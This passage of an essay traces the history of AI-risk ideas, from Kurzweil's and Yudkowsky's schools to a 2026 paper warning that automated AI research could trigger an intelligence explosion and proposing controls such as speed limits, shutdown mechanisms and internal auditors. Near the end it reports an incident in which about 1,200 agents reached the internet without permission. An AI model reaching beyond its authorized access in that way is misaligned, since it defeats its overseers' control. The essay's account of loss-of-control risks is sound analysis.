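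Two claims can have common origins and still be different. A graph of computing prices can be accurate even if Good's loop of machines designing better machines soon stops, and the loop could accelerate after prices have stopped falling. Huxley's politics are relevant to plans for improving human beings, but not to whether software can improve software.

The schools' advice also differs. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of any AI more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Kurzweil refused to sign because he thought the criterion was too vague and the benefits of AI too important. Yudkowsky refused because he thought six months was far too little, and he called for an indefinite worldwide halt. A critic could fairly say, though, that both men assumed that superintelligence was possible and would decide humanity's future.

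The charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is easier to test. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. That weakens the charge as it applies to the public. Donations and government priorities are better places to look for an effect, and the experiments provide little evidence about either.

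Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on where anyone's ideas came from. Engineers normally specify what a system is for and test it for that use. Nobody can do this for a system meant to do everything, so Gebru and Torres recommend building AI for defined tasks. Yudkowsky would reject most of their account of him, but he too thought researchers were building machines whose behaviour they could not guarantee.

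### Altman's essay and the warning of September 2026

Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025) borrows from all three schools. Altman begins by claiming that people are already "past the event horizon", which is Vinge's image, though Altman goes on to describe what lies beyond it. He calls the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". But his outlook is mostly Kurzweil's. He expected wonders to become routine and people to merge with machines slowly, along "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He wanted developers to solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

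He hoped people would pass through superintelligence "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully". Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models by late September 2026.

Stan was writing about the paper by Chan and colleagues on what happens if automating AI research triggers an intelligence explosion. Its more than 20 authors, all writing in a personal capacity, include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark are also authors. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at research, a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

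The authors share the Institute's central fear that people may irreversibly lose control of superintelligent systems, but they are less certain than Yudkowsky was. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, notes that they consider an explosion far from certain, and that shortages of computing power, slow training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it. They also worry that a modest lead in AI could become a decisive one and weaken the checks on governments and companies. Neither school had made that a main theme in the 2000s, although Hibbard raised it against Kurzweil.

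Their method of extrapolating from measured trends owes something to the accelerating-change school. Stan reports a tentative estimate that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that take months. Yudkowsky had refused to use any trend to predict when AI would arrive.

The remedies differ from the Institute's too. Salamon had thought it hopeless to try to control an intelligence explosion once it had begun. Chan and colleagues propose a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities, ways to shut down risky experiments, and auditors inside the companies. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) reports a comparison with the inspectors that American regulators keep at nuclear power plants. These measures make sense if an explosion takes months in large data centres, but they would be of little use if it took an afternoon. Chan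 and colleagues do warn that it may be too late to act once the process begins, so they want the controls in place beforehand.

People who expect gradual progress are no longer necessarily optimistic either. Christiano, who has long expected a gradual takeoff, spoke that month of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

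### Inherited ideas or new evidence?

Altman has publicly credited Yudkowsky and Bostrom, so his reading came largely from the intelligence-explosion school, whose pessimism he rejected. His view that progress will be smooth and that humans will merge with machines slowly resembles Kurzweil's, but he might have reached it on his own, since he runs a company that releases a better model every few months.

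The 2026 paper is harder to trace because its main phrase comes from Good, and people often take it directly from him. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) moves from Good's prediction to today's coding models without mentioning the Institute. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the blogger jefftk (2026) says he has only seen Good's paper cited for a single paragraph.

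"Recursive self-improvement" is a better clue, since *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* credits the term to Yudkowsky in 2001. Clark, one of the paper's authors, also uses the older vocabulary. He published a story in *Import AI 458* about what a "positive singularity" might look like, the phrase Muehlhauser had used shortly before the Institute changed its name. Shared vocabulary is poor evidence of why someone came to believe an idea, though it does show that the idea was in circulation.

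Hinton, by contrast, changed his mind because of the performance of large language models. He had worked on neural networks for decades and had thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. When he left Google in 2023, he spoke mainly about bad actors and the loss of human control. By 2025, as Fortune (2026) recounts, he was also warning that the economic system would let rich people use AI to replace workers, a concern that neither school had led him to.

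The success of deep learning is therefore the strongest rival explanation for today's concern. Chan, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, describe human-level AI a decade earlier as "far-fetched speculation". It is now a target for many of the largest AI organisations. The timing also fits this explanation. Hinton and Bengio took up the cause within months of the release of ChatGPT, by which time the Institute had been making its case for more than twenty years.

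Actual misbehaviour is another cause. The 2026 paper cites an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents reached the internet without permission. Olson adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had done things that outside evaluators might consider problematic, though most caused no known harm.

Deep learning explains why so many people became worried when they did. It explains less clearly why they worried about machines taking control, since the same systems could have prompted concern only about jobs, fraud or weapons. When the models arrived, the Institute and Bostrom had already developed an account of the danger of losing control, but others had warned of it earlier. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that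 pursue a purpose nobody can interrupt. Without the Institute, researchers could have returned to Turing and Wiener, though probably with less technical work to build on.

Current disagreements also differ from the original split. At a July 2025 workshop, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, heard from some experts who expected fully automated AI research and others who saw AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. In a survey reported by Semafor, 23 of 25 experts thought an intelligence explosion could follow if AI took over AI researchers' work, and 20 considered the danger both severe and urgent. In such interviews, academics have been more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Where someone works may now predict their view better than whether they first read Kurzweil or Yudkowsky.

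Journalists have gone back to the word "singularity." Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines it as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, a definition that combines the two schools' ideas.

One can also argue for superintelligence with hardly any of the old theory. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who had spoken at the Institute's last Summit before the sale, objected in an open letter that intelligence is not a quantity one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will continue to improve and at some point surpass humans. His argument does not depend on a feedback loop or a chart of computing prices, although it still extends a trend, as Kurzweil's did.
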